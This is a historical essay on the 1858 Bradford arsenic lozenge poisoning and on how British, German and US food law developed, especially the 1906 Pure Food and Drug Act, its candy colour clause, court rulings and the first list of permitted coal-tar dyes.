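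The trader sold about 1,000 lozenges on Saturday 30 October. Padgett's *'A Fatal Mistake'* reports that the local analyst, Felix Rimmington, found about nine grains of arsenic in most of those he tested, twice the dose then considered fatal. Atlas Obscura's *How Tainted Treats Led to a Halloween Tragedy in 1858* reports that the sweetmaker added the 12 pounds of arsenic to 40 pounds of lozenge mixture, so each lozenge was about 23% arsenic. The 1,000 lozenges weighed five pounds, or 35,000 grains, so each weighed 35 grains and contained about 8 grains of arsenic, close to what Rimmington found.

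Thirteen children and seven adults died, by Atlas Obscura's count, and more than 200 people fell ill. Rimmington also detected traces of lead chromate, so the lozenges may have contained a poisonous colour too, but the arsenic caused the deaths.

Prosecutors charged Neal, Hodgson and Goddard with manslaughter, but none was convicted. The judge dismissed the cases against Neal and Goddard and then stopped Hodgson's trial, because he considered the deaths an accident. Putting gypsum in sweets was legal. The first substance on the American lists, terra alba, is another name for gypsum, so a law like Delaware's would have barred Neal from using the powder he meant to buy.

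### The British and German laws

The Bradford deaths helped bring about the Adulteration of Food or Drink Act, which Parliament passed in 1860. The legal scholar Jillian London thinks they did much to raise public outrage but were far from the only cause. The campaign against adulteration was already well under way. Hassall had examined some 3,000 food samples between 1850 and 1856 and found 65% of them adulterated. The Act would have done little about Bradford. It punished people who sold food they knew contained something harmful, and nobody who handled the lozenges knew they contained arsenic. It also punished people who sold adulterated food as pure, but the maximum penalty for either offence was £5.

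The Pharmacy Act of 1868 dealt much more directly with what had gone wrong in Hodgson's shop. It allowed only qualified druggists and pharmacists to sell dangerous poisons, and required sellers to label named poisons and register the buyers. An Act of 1851 had already required sellers to record sales of arsenic and, unless it was for medicine, to colour it with soot or indigo so that nobody would mistake it for another white powder. Those precautions did not help in Hodgson's shop because the seller thought he was selling gypsum.

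Padgett and a museum curator whom Atlas Obscura interviewed both count the Bradford accident among the causes of the 1868 Act. That is plausible, because the Act's rules closely match the circumstances of the accident. But the Act took ten years to pass, and the pharmacists' own society had opposed a poisons bill in 1859.

Padgett also links the deaths to the Sale of Food and Drugs Act of 1875, which forbade adulteration that the seller did not declare. This connection is much looser, because the Act came 17 years after the deaths and the weak Act of 1860 came in between. The 1875 Act did, however, have local chemists to enforce it. Rimmington, who became Bradford's official analyst in 1874, tested suspect foods for the authorities, including a "butter" that contained no butter.

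A German law of July 1887 banned food colours that contained any of a list of named substances, including lead, arsenic, mercury, copper and chromium. A German prosecutor therefore did not have to argue, as a Californian one did, about whether chrome yellow was poisonous.

Both countries also tested food on a scale that American states did not attempt. In 1878, nine years before the law on colours, the German government had 231,478 samples of various goods analysed and won 3,352 convictions. Angell gave these figures to the Boston Board of Trade in 1880, in the paper that the House Committee on Epidemic Diseases later reprinted. In Britain in 1879, about 80 public analysts tested 16,772 samples and found 2,978, or 18%, adulterated. The figures do not show which country had the purer food, because the German ones count convictions and the British ones count adulterated samples.

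## Why did Congress pass the Act in 1906?

Members of Congress had been proposing national food laws for 27 years before one passed. One early bill began as an entry in an 1879 contest, in which a wholesale grocer offered prize money for a model food law. An English food analyst won by adapting the British Act of 1875 to American conditions. According to the FDA's *The Long Struggle for the Law*, a Connecticut congressman introduced a revised version in 1881.

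It failed, as almost all similar measures did. Reier's *The Struggle for Federal Food and Drugs Legislation* cites a count of 190 measures to protect buyers of food or drugs between January 1879 and June 1906. Eight became law, nine passed only one house, and 141 were never heard of again. Congress legislated much more easily on imports or a single product, such as margarine, than on food in general. In 1884, the year of the New York candy seizure, a House resolution merely to investigate adulteration won 14 votes.

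### Why the earlier bills failed

Southern Democrats openly opposed the bills, arguing that protecting health was the states' responsibility. A Georgia congressman said that the federal government was not created "for the purpose of cutting your toe nails or corns". Firms that profited from adulteration mostly opposed the bills covertly, through allies who always claimed that some other bill was more urgent.

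Firms that wanted a law also disagreed about what it should say. Butter makers disagreed with margarine makers, and makers of cream-of-tartar baking powder disagreed with makers of alum baking powder. The worst quarrel was over whisky. Distillers sold aged spirit, while "rectifiers" made a cheaper drink from pure alcohol, colouring and flavouring. Representative James Mann of Illinois told the House that each side had asked for an amendment that would have put the other out of business (Congressional Record, 1906).

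Even so, the bills were gaining support. The Senate passed one in 1892, but the House let it die. The House passed one in each of the two Congresses between 1901 and 1905, the second time by 201 to 68, but the Senate passed neither. In February 1903 it voted 32 to 28 against taking up the first, and in 1905 it debated the second without voting on it.

### Wiley and the Poison Squad

Harvey Wiley became chief chemist of the Department of Agriculture in 1883 and made investigating adulteration his bureau's main work. The bureau's *Bulletin No. 13* published analyses of nearly every class of food. Wiley at first regarded adulteration as a mostly harmless fraud, but he came to think that some of it endangered health. He toured the country giving speeches, and between 1898 and 1900 he used three National Pure Food and Drug Congresses to seek a bill that all the rival trades could accept. Candy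 makers, brewers, beekeepers and the Women's Christian Temperance Union sent delegates.

State chemists also supplied evidence of adulteration. In January 1905 Senator Porter McCumber of North Dakota published findings by his state's food commissioner, E. F. Ladd, who reported 20 to 45 grains of borax or boric acid in a pound of sausage or hamburger. The daily medical dose was five to nine grains, so a pound of meat held roughly two to nine times that amount. Ladd also found copper salts, which packers used to keep vegetables green, in 90% of "French" peas, and adulteration in about 70% of cocoas and chocolates. However, McCumber was campaigning for the bill and had reason to choose the most alarming results.

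In 1902 Wiley began his best-known work, an experiment in which he gave preservatives to young men from the Department of Agriculture, who ate all their meals at a common table. The first group had twelve members. Wiley recorded each man's condition on ordinary food, added a preservative in rising doses, and then removed it to see whether the man recovered. Over five years he tested borax, salicylic acid, sulphites, benzoates and formaldehyde, among others. Newspapers called the volunteers the "Poison Squad".

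Reier overstates the evidence in writing that the trials "proved conclusively" that such preservatives are harmful. The men generally knew what they were swallowing, and no second group ate the same meals without the preservative, so symptoms of a cold or of worry could be mistaken for effects of borax. The effects of large doses are also a poor guide to those of small ones. The trials could have missed a real danger too, because if a preservative harmed one person in 50, a group of twelve would have about a 78% chance (0.98¹²) of including nobody susceptible. Nor can results from healthy young men show that a preservative is safe for children or invalids.

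Four years after the trials began, Congress still did not consider it settled whether small amounts of preservative were harmful. Mann told the House that his committee did not think it knew enough to decide, and its bill would have let anyone with an interest in the matter demand a panel of five experts. The trials helped the campaign far more as publicity than as evidence, because they made newspaper readers aware of adulteration and the pending bill. They added little to the case against candy colours, since the trials before 1906 dealt with preservatives.

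### The women's clubs and the patent medicines

In 1904 the General Federation of Women's Clubs, whose members could not vote in most states, set up a Pure Food Committee. It wrote about 2,000 letters, sent circulars to every state and put on exhibits. The Congressional Record for early June 1906, when the bill was waiting in the House, lists a petition for it from a federation delegation representing 42,000 women.

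The most effective journalism of 1905 was about medicine. Samuel Hopkins Adams wrote twelve articles for *Collier's Weekly* called "The Great American Fraud", seven of which appeared before the Act passed. He set chemists' analyses beside the makers' advertisements. Liquozone, advertised as a cure for 37 diseases, was about 99% water with a little sulphuric and sulphurous acid. Peruna was 28% alcohol, cost eight and a half cents to make and sold for a dollar.

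Many newspapers had a financial reason to ignore such findings. The president of the Proprietary Association, the medicine makers' trade body, had advertising contracts with some 15,000 newspapers, and he included a clause that voided the contract if the newspaper's state banned the sale of proprietary medicines. *Collier's* published the clause.

### The Senate vote and *The Jungle*

President Theodore Roosevelt asked Congress for a food and drug law in his annual message of December 1905. Senator Weldon Heyburn of Idaho reintroduced his bill, S. 88, the same month. Heyburn chaired the committee on manufactures, a post few senators had wanted because it meant managing a bill they expected to fail. By 20 January 1906, The Morning Oregonian's *No Longer a Joke* (1906) reported from Washington that the bill had a good chance of passing the Senate soon.

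The Senate passed the bill by 63 votes to 4 on 21 February 1906, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. All four opponents objected on constitutional grounds. Nelson Aldrich of Rhode Island, the Republican leader and a longtime opponent of food bills, had asked whether Congress should prescribe what Americans ate and drank. McCumber replied that the bill would let people buy the food they actually wanted. EBSCO's *Pure Food and Drug Act and Meat Inspection Act* attributes Aldrich's decision to allow a vote to a change in public opinion.

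Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* came out as a book too late to have influenced the Senate's vote. Reier gives only the month, February 1906, but reference works usually give 26 February, five days after the vote. The Wilson Quarterly's *Hearts and Stomachs* (2020) dates the novel to 1905, when it ran as a serial in *The Appeal to Reason*, a socialist newspaper with a quarter of a million subscribers. Some senators may have heard of the serial, but it caused far less alarm than the book did. The table shows how the food bill and the campaign over meat overlapped.

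| Date | Food and drug bill | Meat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 1905 | Roosevelt asks Congress for a law | |
| 10 January 1906 | The Senate takes up S. 88 | |
| 21 February | The Senate passes it | |
| Late February | | *The Jungle* appears as a book |
| March | | Senator Albert Beveridge reads it and alerts Roosevelt |
| 25 May | | The Senate adopts Beveridge's inspection amendment |
| 4 June | | Roosevelt sends the House part of his inspectors' report |
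| 21–23 June | The House debates and passes its version | |
| 29 June | Both houses accept a compromise | Both houses accept a compromise |
| 30 June | Roosevelt signs | Roosevelt signs |

Sinclair had spent seven weeks in the Chicago stockyards and wanted to convert readers to socialism, but they noticed a few pages about diseased and filthy meat instead. The Department of Agriculture sent three men to investigate. Roosevelt feared they would cover up for the packers, so he also sent Charles Neill, the labour commissioner, and James Reynolds, a reformer, who confirmed much of what Sinclair had written about the dirt.

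Histories often repeat that the scandal cut meat sales in half. *Eugenics and the Development of U.S. Food and Drug Law*, by Kracov, quotes the historian James Harvey Young saying so. Thomas Wilson, a major Chicago meatpacker, gave the figure in testimony to a House committee. He was in a position to know, but he also wanted favourable terms from Congress, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

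### Mann's cherries

The food bill was stalled in the House for four months. Mann blamed appropriation bills, which took precedence. The FDA's history suggests that House leaders meant to let the bill lapse quietly until Roosevelt called in the Speaker and insisted on a vote. Both accounts can be true, since appropriations were also a standard excuse for delay. Wiley later complained that Roosevelt had received too much credit.

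On 21 June Mann covered two tables in front of the Speaker's desk with suspect groceries and a set of scales. According to The New York Times' *Short-weight Packages and Doctored Cherries Shown*, nearly every member came to look, and when Mann seemed to be finishing, they shouted for him to go on. He had "pure honey" made entirely of glucose, and peppercorns made of tapioca and lamp black.

Mann also held up a bottle of bright red cherries. The packer had picked them green, removed all their colour with acid and dyed them with an aniline dye, one of the coal-tar colours. Accounts differ on how dangerous Mann said they were. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *The Pure Food and Drug Act* quotes him as calling the dye "poisonous in any quantity". The *Times* reported that he said he did not know whether eating the whole bottle would kill anybody. Members could revise their speeches before the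 government printed them, so the milder version may be closer to what the House heard. Mann showed that a dye could hide how fruit had been treated, but he offered no test to show that the dye was poisonous.

Candy played a small part in the passage of the Act. Mann mentioned that some of an importer's rotten eggs, preserved in boric acid, went into confectionery. The list of adulterants he put in the Congressional Record included chrome yellow and Scheele's green, which dealers used to colour whole coffee beans. Reier's history of the campaign mentions candy once, in a remark by the journalist Walter Lippmann that a vivid account of it "would have to be suppressed". No article about sweets had nearly as much effect as Adams's writing on medicines or Sinclair's on meat.

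Mann spent much more of his speech on narcotics. The Senate bill did not require medicine labels to state the amount of certain drugs, so his committee had added that requirement. Doctors and the *New York Tribune* nevertheless urged him to support the Senate bill because they thought it was stricter on narcotics. Mann accused the Proprietary Association of spreading the confusion. The committee first wanted labels to declare any "other poisonous substance" too, but decided that nobody could define the phrase and that it might force makers to reveal whole formulas. It proposed a list of named drugs instead.

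William Adamson, the Georgia Democrat who led the opposition, said that millions of old women knew more about good eating than Wiley and "all of his apothecary shop". The House passed the bill on 23 June by 241 to 17, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 59th Congress*. Some summaries give 143 to 72 on 20 June, but that cannot be the vote on passage because the *Times* reported that debate opened the next day. It may have been a procedural vote. Negotiators from the two houses kept the requirement to label narcotics but dropped a House clause letting the Secretary of Agriculture set food standards. Roosevelt approved S. 88 on 30 June, according to the official text printed by the U.S. Congress.

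### Did business want the law?

Since the 1960s some historians have argued that food regulation served the companies it regulated. Gabriel Kolko made this case about the big meatpackers, who could afford inspection more easily than small rivals and needed it to sell abroad. Marc Law, an economist who has surveyed the history of food and drug regulation, reports that Kolko saw the Pure Food and Drug Act similarly, as something large national manufacturers could use against smaller local firms.

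Wood (2012), in *The Strategic Use of Public Policy*, finds that many food and drug manufacturers had a substantial interest in the Act and worked for it. One reason was that state laws contradicted each other. A jam maker complained of having to "manufacture differently for each state". A single national standard would help any firm that sold across state lines, and the largest firms did this most.

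But the manufacturers did not get the bill they asked for. In the Senate, Hernando Money of Mississippi offered a substitute drafted by the secretary of the National Food Manufacturers' Association, with the approval of 300 companies. McCumber objected that it would be hard to enforce, would interfere with state laws and did not cover patent medicines, and the substitute failed. The medicine makers and whisky rectifiers, both well organised, fought the main bill for years and lost.

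The packers' early behaviour in 1906 also fits Kolko's account badly. They prompted more than a thousand telegrams urging Roosevelt not to publish his inspectors' report, and changed sides only when they saw that federal inspection could win back their customers. They then won favourable terms, under which taxpayers would pay $3 million a year for inspection and cans would not have to carry the inspection date.

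Historians disagree even about who wanted the meat laws of the 1890s. The Wilson Quarterly states that the major packers supported them and pressed for stricter enforcement to drive out smaller firms. Law cites research suggesting that local butchers and slaughterhouses wanted inspection to protect them from the big Midwestern packers. Both groups may have hoped to gain, but if small firms sought the laws as protection against large ones, the laws are poor evidence that large firms wrote the rules.

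Law also explains why business support for the Act need not mean that the public lost. A sweet that contains a little lead is an example of what economists call a credence good, because the buyer cannot judge its quality even after eating it. For such goods, a law that catches cheats can help both honest firms and their customers.

### Did Wiley's bureau want it for itself?

Other scholars explain the Act through the actions of officials. Clayton Coppin and Jack High (1999) call Wiley a "bureaucratic entrepreneur" who cultivated supporters of regulation to secure a permanent job for his agency. Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) is less cynical about motives. Carpenter argues that some federal agencies won real independence because their leaders built a reputation for expertise and a network of supporters in many different groups, which made it politically damaging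 for politicians to refuse them.

Wiley's career fits this closely. His allies included state chemists, doctors, club women, journalists and part of the food industry, and the Act gave his bureau the job of finding violations and preparing cases for the courts. He managed this although he was often at odds with his superior, Secretary of Agriculture James Wilson. Still, an agency can gain power from a law without having caused it, and Wiley had been chief chemist for 23 years when Congress acted. He also failed to get the food standards he and his fellow chemists wanted.

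### Law and Libecap's test

In *The Determinants of Progressive Reform* (2004), Marc Law and Gary Libecap used the legislative history and statistical analysis to compare three explanations for the Act: that it protected the public, that it served particular producers, and that officials and the press manipulated information to get it passed. They found some truth in all three. Producers, consumers and officials each tried to shape the law to their own benefit, and Kracov quotes their conclusion that "the muckraking press influenced the timing of adoption". In a later summary, Law wrote that consumers took a strong interest only at the last minute, after the journalism of 1905 and 1906.

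This explanation is more convincing than any single cause, although how much each cause mattered remains uncertain. The final votes are weak evidence of motives, because only four senators and 17 representatives voted no, and a politician who disliked the bill had good reason to vote for it once it was certain to pass. Several possible causes, including Adams's articles, the women's letters, the doctors' lobbying and Roosevelt's message, also fell within about two years of each other, and no statistical method can cleanly separate their effects on a single law.

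### How far exposé caused statute

Most of the support for a pure food law came before the famous exposés. Three-quarters of the House members who voted had supported a pure food bill before Adams wrote about medicines or Sinclair about meat. In the Senate, the 1903 motion would have succeeded if three senators had changed sides. People who had spent two decades publishing analyses and arguing over drafts had built this support.

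Publicity gave the campaign what it had lacked, a way past the few leaders who decided which bills came to a vote. By early 1906 it had become embarrassing for Aldrich to keep blocking the bill, and in June the meat scandal made it hard for the House to go home without passing it. The bill would probably have passed even without *The Jungle*, since it would have remained before Congress until March 1907 and the House had already approved similar bills twice. But it could also have died in committee, as so many earlier bills had.

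The exposés most clearly influenced the law's provisions on medicines, where the House committee drew on cases that Adams had supplied. Their link to the candy provision is much weaker. The confectionery clause followed wording that states had used since the 1890s, and it became federal law as part of a bill that Congress passed mainly because of public anger about other things.

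## What did the 1906 Act say about colours, and what did it leave out?

The Pure Food and Drug Act was stricter about candy than about other food. Under section 7 as enacted, candy was adulterated if it contained "terra alba, barytes, talc, chrome yellow, or other mineral substance", a poisonous colour or flavour, or any other ingredient harmful to health. Other food broke the rule on poisons only if it contained an "added" ingredient "which may render such article injurious to health", so a prosecutor had to consider how the food might affect the person who ate it. The same substance could therefore be illegal in candy but legal in other food.

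| Substance or standard | Candy | Other food | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome yellow | Illegal | Illegal if it might make the food injurious, or if it hid poor quality | No specific rule |
| Alcohol | Illegal | No duty to state the amount | Label must state the amount |
| Morphine, cocaine and similar drugs | Illegal | Label must state the amount | Label must state the amount |
| Official tests of purity | None | None | Those in the standard drug manuals, for drugs sold under a name in them |

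### A ban without a number

The confectionery clause set no maximum for lead or any other substance, and it specified no method of analysis. Congress could have supplied both, since for many medicines it adopted the standards and tests in the *United States Pharmacopoeia*. The Department of Agriculture had published standards for food, but its definition of candy used the same list of forbidden ingredients as the Act.

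The Act also contained no list of permitted colours, and it named only one that confectioners could not use. Greeley (1907), in *The Food and Drugs Act, June 30, 1906*, a legal guide for manufacturers, pointed out that the Act did not identify the other poisonous colours or expressly authorise any official to do so. Three cabinet secretaries had made regulations giving that job to the Secretary of Agriculture, but Greeley advised that the Secretary's opinion would not bind a court. A confectioner who used an unapproved colour risked prosecution, but would win by persuading the court that the colour was harmless. The list of permitted dyes that the Department of Agriculture issued later in 1907 had the same weakness.

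Greeley also reported a dispute over whether coal-tar colours were "mineral substances". If they were, the Act banned all of them from candy, however safe. Greeley expected the department to allow the colours it approved.

The regulations set one numerical limit on colouring, which could make up no more than one part in 800, or 0.125%, of a blend (a mixture of similar foods). The limit was meant to stop manufacturers from using colouring as cheap bulk, not to prevent poisoning. The imagined Victorian sweet with 0.1% chrome yellow would have met the limit, although the confectionery clause would still have made it illegal.

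Colouring food was otherwise lawful if the colour was harmless and did not hide damage or poor quality. Greeley's example of an illegal use was tinting milk to make it look richer than it was. A confectioner could freely use a harmless red in a boiled sweet because it did not hide any defect.

### What labels had to state

Section 8 required medicine labels to state the amount of alcohol, morphine, opium, cocaine, heroin, chloroform, cannabis and a few other drugs in the product. Food labels had to declare the same drugs except alcohol. All of these drugs were illegal in candy anyway, so the requirement had no practical effect on it. A confectioner did not have to name the colours or other ingredients in a sweet, or state its weight.

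Lindsey was wrong about a duty to list ingredients, because the Act usually let manufacturers say nothing about them. Anything they did say had to be true. If a mixture contained no harmful additions and was sold under its own distinctive name, not in imitation of something else, its label needed only that name and the place of manufacture. Most other mixtures needed the word "compound", "imitation" or "blend". The clause protecting trade formulas confirms that Congress did not intend to require a general list of ingredients.

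The department sometimes asked for more than this. When a miller asked about the custom of adding wheat flour to rye flour, officials replied that the label had to say the product was a mixture and name its ingredients. Greeley expected that manufacturers would also have to declare their use of permitted coal-tar colours. Some labels after 1906 therefore listed ingredients, which may be how the mistake arose. But the department could not check labels before sale. It received so many requests to approve them that it issued a public notice saying the Act gave it no power to do so.

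### Labels that promised a cure

The ban on false statements appeared to cover medicines that did not work. The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Johnson* (1911) concerned tablets and tonics called "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer". The labels also carried the words "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act". This was the seller's guarantee that the product was legal, but a sick person could easily mistake it for the government's.

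Prosecutors charged that the seller knew the cure claims were false. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, assumed that they were false but ruled that the Act did not cover them. He read the Act to mean that a product was misbranded only if the label misstated what it was. The Act's specific examples, such as a false country of origin or undeclared alcohol, were all of that kind. He also noted that Congress had left the first decision to the Bureau of Chemistry, which could find out what was in a tablet but was not well suited to judge whether it cured cancer. Finally, the Act punished sellers even if they did not know that a label was wrong, and Holmes thought Congress was unlikely to have treated mistaken praise so harshly.

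Three justices dissented. The government had argued that extravagant cure claims were among the main evils that prompted the campaign for the Act, and that Congress had widened the wording because it doubted whether an earlier draft covered them. Congress had also rejected a substitute bill that its supporters preferred because it left out cure claims. Holmes's reading fits the wording reasonably well but is hard to reconcile with this history. Under his reading, the maker of a product like Liquozone could go on promising cures on the label.

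President Taft asked Congress to deal with such claims, writing that there were "none so credulous as sufferers from disease". Congress (1912) responded in August with the Sherley Amendment, which made a medicine misbranded if its label carried a "false and fraudulent" claim about its curative effect. The word "fraudulent" meant the government had to prove both that the medicine did not work and that the seller meant to deceive, so sellers who sincerely believed in a worthless remedy were safe.

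In 1916 the Supreme Court upheld the amendment in *Seven Cases of Eckman's Alterative v. United States*. Justice Hughes, who had written the dissent in *Johnson*, wrote the opinion. Congress removed the fraud requirement in 1938 because the requirement had seriously handicapped the government, according to the legal handbook chapter *§2.3 Act of 1938*.

### How the government enforced the Act

The new law closed two gaps that had weakened the state candy laws. If a Philadelphia factory shipped drops coloured with chrome yellow to Georgia, it now committed a federal crime, whether or not the owner knew what was in the colouring. The Senate's bill had covered only people who broke the law "knowingly", but the House removed the word. If the Georgia shopkeeper had a signed guarantee from the manufacturer that the candy was legal, the government would prosecute the manufacturer instead.

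Other gaps remained, because Congress could regulate trade between states but not manufacturing within one. If the factory sold the same drops only in Pennsylvania, it broke no federal law. A shopkeeper who sold candy from another state was liable only if he passed it on in its original unbroken package, so opening the box and selling the sweets loose, as children often bought them, did not break federal law.

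A case usually began when a government agent bought a sample. The Act did not require dealers to hand one over, and Greeley told readers to treat anyone who demanded a free sample as an impostor. The agent divided the sample into three parts and gave one to the seller or the manufacturer, who could have a private chemist test it. The Bureau of Chemistry tested the government's share. If the bureau found a violation, the accused could answer the charge at a hearing before the case went further.

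If the answer given at the hearing failed, the Secretary of Agriculture sent the results to a federal district attorney, who had to prosecute. The government published its findings only after a court had ruled. Greeley considered the hearing extremely important for manufacturers, because a successful answer could keep the accusation from becoming public. The guide says that proceedings could begin only through the Secretary, but the Act also required district attorneys to act on satisfactory evidence from state food officers.

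Federal officials had no clear right to enter a factory. The regulations provided for inspections, but Greeley could find no basis for them in the Act, which set no penalty for refusing one. A Pennsylvania confectioner could keep a barrel of chrome yellow in his workroom and break federal law only when he shipped a sweet that contained it.

According to the FDA, the government could enforce the Act only by prosecuting the offender or seizing the goods. The maximum fine for shipping illegal food to another state was $200 for a first offence. A repeat offender could be fined up to $300, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. Manufacturing illegal food in the District of Columbia or a territory could bring a fine of up to $500 and a year in prison, even for a first offence.

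The penalties courts imposed could be trivial. The National Library of Medicine's *Notice of Judgment No. 2528* (1913) records that a Missouri company paid $1 and costs for shipping adulterated and misbranded "chocolate beans" to Nebraska. The government had seized the goods two years earlier. The National Library of Medicine's *Notice of Judgment No. 2591* (1913) records that the owners of a New York firm pleaded guilty to misbranding candy and received a suspended sentence.

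These two cases cannot show what was typical, and one supplier of colours was punished much more heavily. According to a notice held by the National Library of Medicine, a jury convicted the W. B. Wood Manufacturing Company of St. Louis over several shipments, one of them a red colour, and the company paid $3,000 and costs. But prosecutors did not charge the company until 1920, almost three years after it had shipped the colour.

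A confectioner would have had little to fear from the fines. Suppose, using invented figures, that a cheap pigment saved a firm $500 a year and that the chance of conviction was one in ten. The expected fine for a first offence would be at most $20. This is consistent with *How do Regulators Regulate?* (Law, 2006), which argues that regulators had only a limited ability to enforce the Act through deterrence.

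Seizure could cost a company far more than a fine. Landis (1910), in *United States v. 1,950 Boxes of Macaroni et al*, ordered the destruction of five shipments of macaroni coloured with a poisonous dye. In other cases, a court could sell the goods or return them to an owner who posted a bond and promised to obey the law. Greeley thought a published judgment would also practically end sales of the product.

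Greeley also claimed in April 1907, before any prosecution had begun, that the prospect of enforcement had "very largely checked" serious adulteration. This is weak evidence, because Greeley gave no figures and the Act had been in force for less than four months.

### How much poison made food illegal?

The macaroni in the 1910 case contained Martius yellow, a coal-tar dye that manufacturers had added to make it look more attractive. Because macaroni is not candy, the government had to show that the dye might make it injurious. Landis, a federal judge in Illinois, described the dye as "a poison which will kill" and refused to indulge in "hair-splitting speculation" about whether the manufacturers had used too little to do serious harm. He still gave the dose some weight, finding from the evidence that the dye's cumulative effect would damage the health of people for whom macaroni was a staple.

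A case about bleached flour settled the question of dose for most foods. In April 1910 the government seized 625 sacks of flour that a Nebraska mill had bleached with the Alsop process, which mixed the flour with nitrogen peroxide gas and left traces of nitrites. Marshall (1913), in *Lexington Mill & Elevator Co. v. United States*, put the nitrites at three parts per million, while the U.S. Supreme Court later gave 1.8, calculated as nitrogen.

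Government experts testified that nitrites turn haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, into a form that does not release its oxygen. The mill replied that nobody had ever observed harm from bleached flour, and that nitrites also occur in drinking water, bacon, ham and human saliva. The trial judge told the jury that none of this mattered, because the government only had to show that somebody had added a poison in any quantity. The jury found for the government.

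The appeals court overturned the verdict. Marshall reasoned that the Act dealt with whether the food was injurious, not whether the added substance was poisonous in some larger quantity. Marshall also doubted that courts could separate substances that are always harmful from those that are sometimes useful, since a new discovery could make any such ruling look absurd.

In *United States v. Lexington Mill & Elevator Co* (1914), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld this decision and left the burden of proof with the government, but it gave "may" its ordinary meaning. The flour was legal only if the small amount of poison could not "by any possibility" injure the health of any consumer. The government therefore did not have to show that anyone had been harmed, and it could rely on the risk to unusually vulnerable people. The legal handbook chapter *§2.2 Adulteration and Misbranding Under 1906 Act*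 (2022) quotes the Court's reference to "the old and the young, the well and the sick", but it mistakenly states that the Court found the flour adulterated.

The standard, as written, protected consumers well, but the government still had to convince a jury when experts disagreed. In 1916, the U.S. Supreme Court left it to a jury to decide whether the caffeine added to Coca-Cola was harmful.

### How the courts read the candy clause

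Greeley had assumed that the words "other mineral substance" banned every mineral from candy. An appeals court rejected that reading in *French Silver Dragée Co. v. United States* (1910). The company coated sugar sweets with a thin layer of pure silver, which is a mineral. According to Marshall, who relied on the decision in the flour case, the court held that the government had to show that any substance Congress had not named was either harmful or deceptive. It had shown neither for the silver, so the sweets were legal.

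This was sensible, because a literal reading would also have banned salted toffee, but it greatly weakened the clause as a rule about colours. Of the seven poisonous pigments that nineteenth-century confectioners commonly used, Congress had named only chrome yellow. If a sweet contained red lead, verdigris or Scheele's green, the prosecutor now had to prove that it was harmful or deceptive. That would have been easy for an arsenic green, but harder for vermilion, which some people thought harmless when pure.

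*United States v. R. C. Boeckel Co.* (1915) tested the clause on a substance Congress had named. Federal marshals in Massachusetts seized 104 boxes of candy that two makers had rolled in talc to polish it and stop it from sticking. A sample from one maker was 0.1% talc, and a sample from the other was slightly over 0.01%. A 5 g sweet with the smaller proportion would have contained about half a milligram of talc. The trial judge told the jury that a trace detectable only by a skilled chemist did not count, and the jury found the candy not adulterated.

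The appeals court set that verdict aside. Judge Bingham held that any amount of a named substance made candy illegal, whether or not it could harm or deceive anyone. Congress knew that confectioners used talc to add weight cheaply, and chose to ban it altogether instead of asking in each case whether it served that purpose. The same applied to chrome yellow, which Bingham called "an active poison". The ban covered coatings as well as ingredients mixed into the sugar.

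Talc was legal in some foods. Greeley reported that millers could finish rice with one part of talc in 3,000 if the rice carried a tag with instructions to wash the talc off. That was about three times the proportion in the candy sample with less talc. Treating rice and candy differently made some sense, because people don't usually wash sweets before eating them, but the distinction had little to do with any danger from the talc.

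### A flat ban or a legal limit?

The main advantage of a flat ban is that violations are easy to prove. A chemist only had to find chrome yellow in a sweet, but to condemn bleached flour, the government had to win an argument about how a few parts per million affected human blood. Almost four years after seizing the flour, it still had no judgment that would stand.

A ban also works well against a poison that accumulates in the body. Under the rule for other food, a confectioner could have argued that a few yellow drops contained too little lead to hurt anyone, and every other confectioner who sold sweets to the same child could have argued the same. Congress removed that defence by banning the pigment by name.

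It also avoided having to choose a safe dose of lead. Any limit chosen in 1906 could easily have been too high, because the FDA was still lowering its guideline for lead in candy a century later.

*Boeckel* shows the drawback of banning any detectable amount. Half a milligram of talc is useless as a filler, and the government did not have to show that it was dangerous, yet the candy was as illegal as one full of lead. Such a ban also becomes stricter whenever chemists improve their methods, without a legislator deciding that it should. A confectioner could break the law with the same recipe that had passed the year before.

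A legal limit could have avoided this and still been easy to enforce. Bingham compared the candy clause with state laws under which milk counted as adulterated if it was more than 87% water. Courts applied those laws without asking how far over the limit the milk was. Under a limit of 0.05% talc, one of the two *Boeckel* samples would have been legal and the other illegal. To enforce the limit, chemists would have had to measure the talc, not just detect it, and use an agreed method so that two laboratories would get the same result.

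For chrome yellow, though, a limit would have been worse than a ban, because it would have let confectioners add lead up to the maximum even though safer yellows existed. Limits make more sense for traces that a manufacturer cannot fully remove. Modern US law uses both methods, permitting only listed colours and limiting the lead that may contaminate them.

More seriously, legislators can ban or limit only substances they already know about. The general words "poisonous color" were supposed to cover the rest, but the government had to prove that each new colour was poisonous. A manufacturer who wanted a cheap yellow could replace chrome yellow, which was well known to be poisonous, with Martius yellow, a coal-tar dye that Congress had not named. Because the Act did not require anyone to test the dye before it was sold, the government then had to find it in food already on the market, identify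 it and prove that it might do harm.

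## How did testing of colours before sale become compulsory?

The 1906 Act banned poisonous colours from candy but did not specify which dyes were poisonous. On 13 July 1907 the Department of Agriculture issued Food Inspection Decision 76, which named seven coal-tar dyes that manufacturers could use in food without objection from the department. *The Rise of Synthetic Colors in the American Food Industry, 1870–1940* (2016) lists them as amaranth, ponceau 3R, erythrosine, Orange I, naphthol yellow S, light green SF yellowish and indigo disulfo acid. They covered red, orange, yellow, green and blue.

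### Hesse's four rules

The department based the list on a study of 80 dyes then in use in food, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA's Regulation of Color Additives*. The chemist Bernhard Hesse made the selection for Harvey Wiley's Bureau of Chemistry, and later explained it in *Coal-tar colors used in food products* (1912). He followed four rules:

1. Reject any dye that nobody has tested on people or animals.
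2. Reject any dye whose tests gave contradictory results.
3. Reject any dye whose safety remains doubtful after testing.
4. Accept only dyes that were on the US market in 1907, have a definite composition and did well in tests.

Under the Act, a dye that nobody had studied was legal until the government proved that it might do harm, but Hesse rejected such dyes. In effect, a dye had to be shown to be safe to get on his list, a requirement that Congress did not adopt until 53 years later. However, his list did not bind the courts.

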